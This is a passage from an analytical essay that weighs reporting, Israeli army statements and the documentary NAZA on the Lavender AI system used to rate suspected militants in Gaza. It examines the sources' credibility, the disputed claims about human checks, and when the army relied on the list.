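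B. defended the method by saying that everyone in his unit had lost someone on 7 October and that he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier in mourning. A grieving officer who decides case by case may well make more mistakes than a machine, and his mistakes are harder to measure. Abraham told CBC Radio that B. was glad to have a constant statistic to rely on.

But no source gave an error rate for human officers before or during the war, so we can't tell whether Lavender was more accurate. B. also said the threshold and the definition of an operative kept changing, which undermines the idea of a constant statistic. And people still made the decisions that anger was most likely to distort, including how low to set the threshold and how many civilians a strike could kill. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians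 for each junior militant. Those civilians don't count as errors in the 90 percent figure, which covers only the people Lavender marked.

Abraham considers the errors a lesser danger. He told CBC Radio that his main worry was how often such machines are right, because this lets an army create tens of thousands of targets without anyone feeling the weight of killing a man and his family. Ben Daniel makes a similar argument, citing an account of Israeli bombing in which unintended deaths grew as the bombs became more accurate, because their precision became a reason to use them more often. On this view, even without false positives, Lavender could have led to more civilian deaths than the old manual process, because the army would have bombed many more homes.

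## What supports the account and what disputes it

The IDF answered the officers' claims in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said its information systems are merely tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups and said it was not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

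In a longer statement, published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target an analyst identifies, and that nobody may treat a man as a target solely because he is in the database. "Solely" implies that being in the database can count towards treating him as one. The IDF does not explain how a person gets into the database, including whether an analyst enters each name or a program proposes it.

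The army also writes that its tools focus analysts on information "likely to be relevant" to their research. That description fits both an ordinary database, where the analyst decides what is relevant by searching for a name or a phone number, and the system the officers describe, where relevance depended on how the machine rated people.

### The denials compared with the book and the lecture

The army's denial that it predicts who is a militant is the hardest to reconcile with other evidence. The tool Col. Yoav described in his 2023 lecture ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, which is a prediction about who is a militant.

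The army could defend its wording in two ways. It wrote in the present tense, so the sentence could be true if the army had stopped using Yoav's tool by April 2024. It also uses "identify" only for a decision by a human analyst, so by that definition no machine identifies anyone, but this does not explain why it also denied using a system that "tries to predict". Yoav did not name his tool, so his lecture does not prove the denial false for Lavender itself.

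The claim that the tools are only auxiliary agrees with the lecture and the commander's book. Sariel wanted people to decide whether to attack, and Yoav's staff used officers' feedback. But neither source can show what officers did after 7 October 2023.

The army's statement that Lavender was not a list of confirmed operatives could be true even if the system listed 37,000 suspects. The officers would probably accept the statement, since their complaint was that the army attacked people whom nobody had properly confirmed.

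The army's statement about independent examination describes what its directives require. An officer who approved a name in 20 seconds may have broken those directives, but that wouldn't make the statement false. However, +972 Magazine reported that the army gave "sweeping approval" for officers to adopt Lavender's lists without thorough checks. If so, either the directives changed in October 2023 or commanders overrode them. The procedure in force that month would help settle this, but the army has published only a summary and says it updates the procedure as needed.

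The army also disputes media reports that, it says, accused it of using AI to select targets autonomously. The officers did not make that accusation; they said people approved the names but hardly checked them. Abraham's headline, which calls Lavender the "AI machine directing Israel’s bombing spree", goes further than their testimony and gives the army some grounds for its complaint. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

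If Lavender makes no predictions, it presumably has no training data or threshold. But none of these statements mentions the civil defence workers in the training data, the scale from 1 to 100, the sample check or the figure of 37,000. The book and the lecture offer no evidence on these details either. Nobody on either side has given a value for the threshold.

### What other newspapers found

The most useful later evidence comes from The Washington Post's December 2024 report on the army's AI systems. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender gave each person a score estimating how likely he was to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said the score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed addresses and phone numbers, or was named in Hamas files.

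This testimony links Lavender by name to features that Abraham had sourced only to the commander's book. The three people may have read his article, which had made those examples famous eight months earlier. But the examples he took from the book don't include being named in Hamas files, so the three probably had some knowledge of their own. Neither outlet names its sources, so the three may include some of Abraham's six officers. Even so, a second newsroom gathered this testimony itself, which the Guardian had not done.

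Hamas files could be very good or very bad evidence, depending on which ones the army used, and the summary does not specify. A rocket squad's roster would identify fighters directly, but a government payroll would include teachers and clerks, and using it to raise scores would bring back the loose definition of an operative.

The Post also dated Lavender to 2020, three years earlier than Abraham's article suggests. This makes it more likely that Lavender was the tool Yoav described, which the army was already using in May 2021.

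According to the same summary, estimates from the algorithms fed into the Gospel, an "umbrella system" that analysts could query. The army describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests physical objects. If Lavender's scores also fed into it, the two systems were less separate than the army and most of the reporting suggest, and a man's high score could have helped to mark his house as a target.

The army told the Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate, according to the NZ Herald's republished version. An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on any recommendations from the army's "big data processing" systems. A system that makes recommendations is more than a database, but he may have meant the Gospel, which the army openly says makes suggestions.

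Other reporting adds less about how Lavender worked. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters. That report supports the officers' account of what changed after 7 October but not their account of the ratings. The IDF replied that the same rules "yield different outcomes" when an army applies them to different realities. The Associated Press examined the army's use of American-made AI models. An All Israel News article about Unit 8200 mentions only that Lavender "reportedly" flagged tens of thousands of potential targets and adds no new evidence.

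### The soldiers in "NAZA"

Abraham and Rachel Szor's film *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. Its 24 witnesses probably include some of the six in Abraham's article, which would make them weaker support for the article than their number suggests. Abraham and Szor interviewed the soldiers over three years and say they published some of the testimonies almost immediately in their investigative reports. According to the film's Hebrew website, it drew on Local Call's investigations. Reiff (2026), +972's deputy editor, writes in *‘NAZA’ is a blistering indictment of Israel’s deep moral rot* that much of the film will be familiar to the magazine's readers.

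The filmmakers do not say how many of the Lavender article's six officers appear in the film, but at least 18 of the film's 24 soldiers were not sources for the article. Many of these new sources may know nothing about how Lavender rated people, because the film also covers matters such as the bombing of neighbourhoods that the army had told people to leave. The same journalist chose and questioned all the sources for both the article and the film.

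Someone who helped build Lavender would be the most useful witness for the technical claims. The Venice festival's synopsis mentions testimony from people who "designed and operated" the systems behind the killing, but it does not name Lavender. If one of those designers worked on Lavender, that person could corroborate Abraham's only source on what the training data contained, unless he or she is that source.

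### The case against the witnesses

The army argues that the film's witnesses saw too little of the process to describe it. In i24NEWS's *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026), a military official divides targeting into seven stages:

1. Analysts gather and cross-reference intelligence.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target.
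3. Operational staff choose the munition and timing.
4. Legal advisers review the plan.
5. A commander approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
6. Staff check new intelligence just before the attack.
7. A separate unit reviews the result.

The official said all the interviewees worked in the first stage. An analyst might remember a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead on that basis, even if planners later chose a smaller bomb or waited for people to leave. This is a serious objection to testimony about how many civilians the army knowingly killed.

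This objection has less force against the claims about Lavender. Rating people, setting a threshold and checking names are intelligence work, so the people who would know about them work in the first stage. A legal adviser in the fourth stage receives a plan to attack a man whom intelligence officers have already called a militant, and may have no reason to question that.

The second stage is more relevant because, if a separate officer verified every junior suspect in October 2023, B.'s 20 seconds were not the last check on whether the suspect was a militant. That would contradict the officers, who said the army required only a check that the target was male. But the official described the process in general and did not say how it worked in the first weeks of the war.

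This argument also depends on the army knowing who the witnesses are, and the army has expressed doubt about that. On 11 September 2026 the IDF said nobody could verify whether they had served in the army at all, yet 13 days later the official placed all of them in the first stage. The film's website says the soldiers came from intelligence and the operation of fire. Abraham and Szor say one officer cleared homes for bombing after listening to the families inside.

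According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the army also complained that the film cites no directives or records from the time, and that its accounts of strikes lack dates, places and casualty figures. In a Hebrew commentary whose title translates as *The film NAZA's claims against the IDF are grave. So are its journalistic failures*, Fabian (2026) criticises the film for dubious sources, missing context and a lack of investigative rigour.

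Abraham and Szor say that the soldiers feared retaliation and spoke only on condition of anonymity. Details of a strike could reveal who had worked on it, which is a good reason to leave them out, but outsiders still can't check the testimony. The same objection applies to much of the 2024 article, although Abraham could also cite the book and the recorded lecture for that article.

*NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that the filmmakers did not put their allegations to the army before release or give it a copy of the film afterwards. The army therefore relied on press coverage, the filmmakers' own statements and a representative who attended a public screening. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) criticises Israel for condemning the film when almost nobody had seen it. Both complaints are fair, but they do not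 affect the Lavender article, because the army received the Guardian's questions in 2024 and answered them.

The army's seven-point answer of 1 October 2026 mostly concerns strikes. On Lavender, the army repeats that the database helps analysts and does not contain approved targets, according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It also denies that its directives ever automatically authorised putting a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative. The official who spoke to i24NEWS thought the witness had confused permission with a limit above which a more senior commander must approve the strike. That is plausible, but a junior commander could treat such a limit as permission for anything below it, unless he really assessed each strike separately.

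The army also says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents after strikes. Those reviews could show how often a man Lavender had marked turned out to be a civilian, but the army gives no such figure in its response to the film.

*Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, an interview from the news agency The Media Line that ran in The Jerusalem Post, offers a different defence. It discusses how the army uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage. A program that accurately counts the people in a house may save lives, but it cannot correct a mistake about whether the man living there is a militant.

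### When the army relied on the list

The article's own dates make it hard to tell how many strikes depended on Lavender.

| Time | What happened | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two of the war | The army bombed junior militants on a mass scale, then stopped | E. |
| First weeks | The army "almost completely relied on Lavender" | Officers, number not given |
| About two weeks in | The army approved automatic use of the lists | Officers, number not given |
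| A few weeks in, when brigades entered Gaza | The tracking programs grew from several thousand people to tens of thousands | One officer |
| About the first two months | The army used Lavender intensively | Abraham, on CBC Radio |

E. and the officer who described the tracking programs disagree about how the bombing changed over time, as well as how long it lasted. E. says attacks on junior militants began on a huge scale and then dropped off, while the officer says the army began with a narrower group and added everyone else later.

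Both could be right if E. was counting strikes and the other officer was counting names. The tracking programs could have held tens of thousands of people while the army was bombing few of them. One officer said he added names because attacks had fallen, so a longer list did not necessarily mean more bombing. E. may also have known only about his own unit's work, or have meant that the most intense bombing ended while attacks on junior militants continued at a lower rate.

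The date of the approval roughly limits how many attacks automatic use can explain. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, 34 days after the war began. At a steady pace, it would have attacked about 6,200 of them in the first 14 days, before the approval. The number was probably higher, because the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours. At least two-fifths of the targets were therefore attacked too early for automatic adoption of Lavender's lists to explain them. Lavender does not necessarily explain the rest either, since the total includes tunnels, launchers and other structures.

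Lavender could still have supplied names in the first two weeks, when officers used it as an auxiliary tool and checked its suggestions more carefully. But if E. was right that the mass bombing was over by the end of those two weeks, most strikes on junior militants came before the army dropped those checks. The main cause of those strikes would then be the commanders' decision to designate every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, which they could have made without Lavender.
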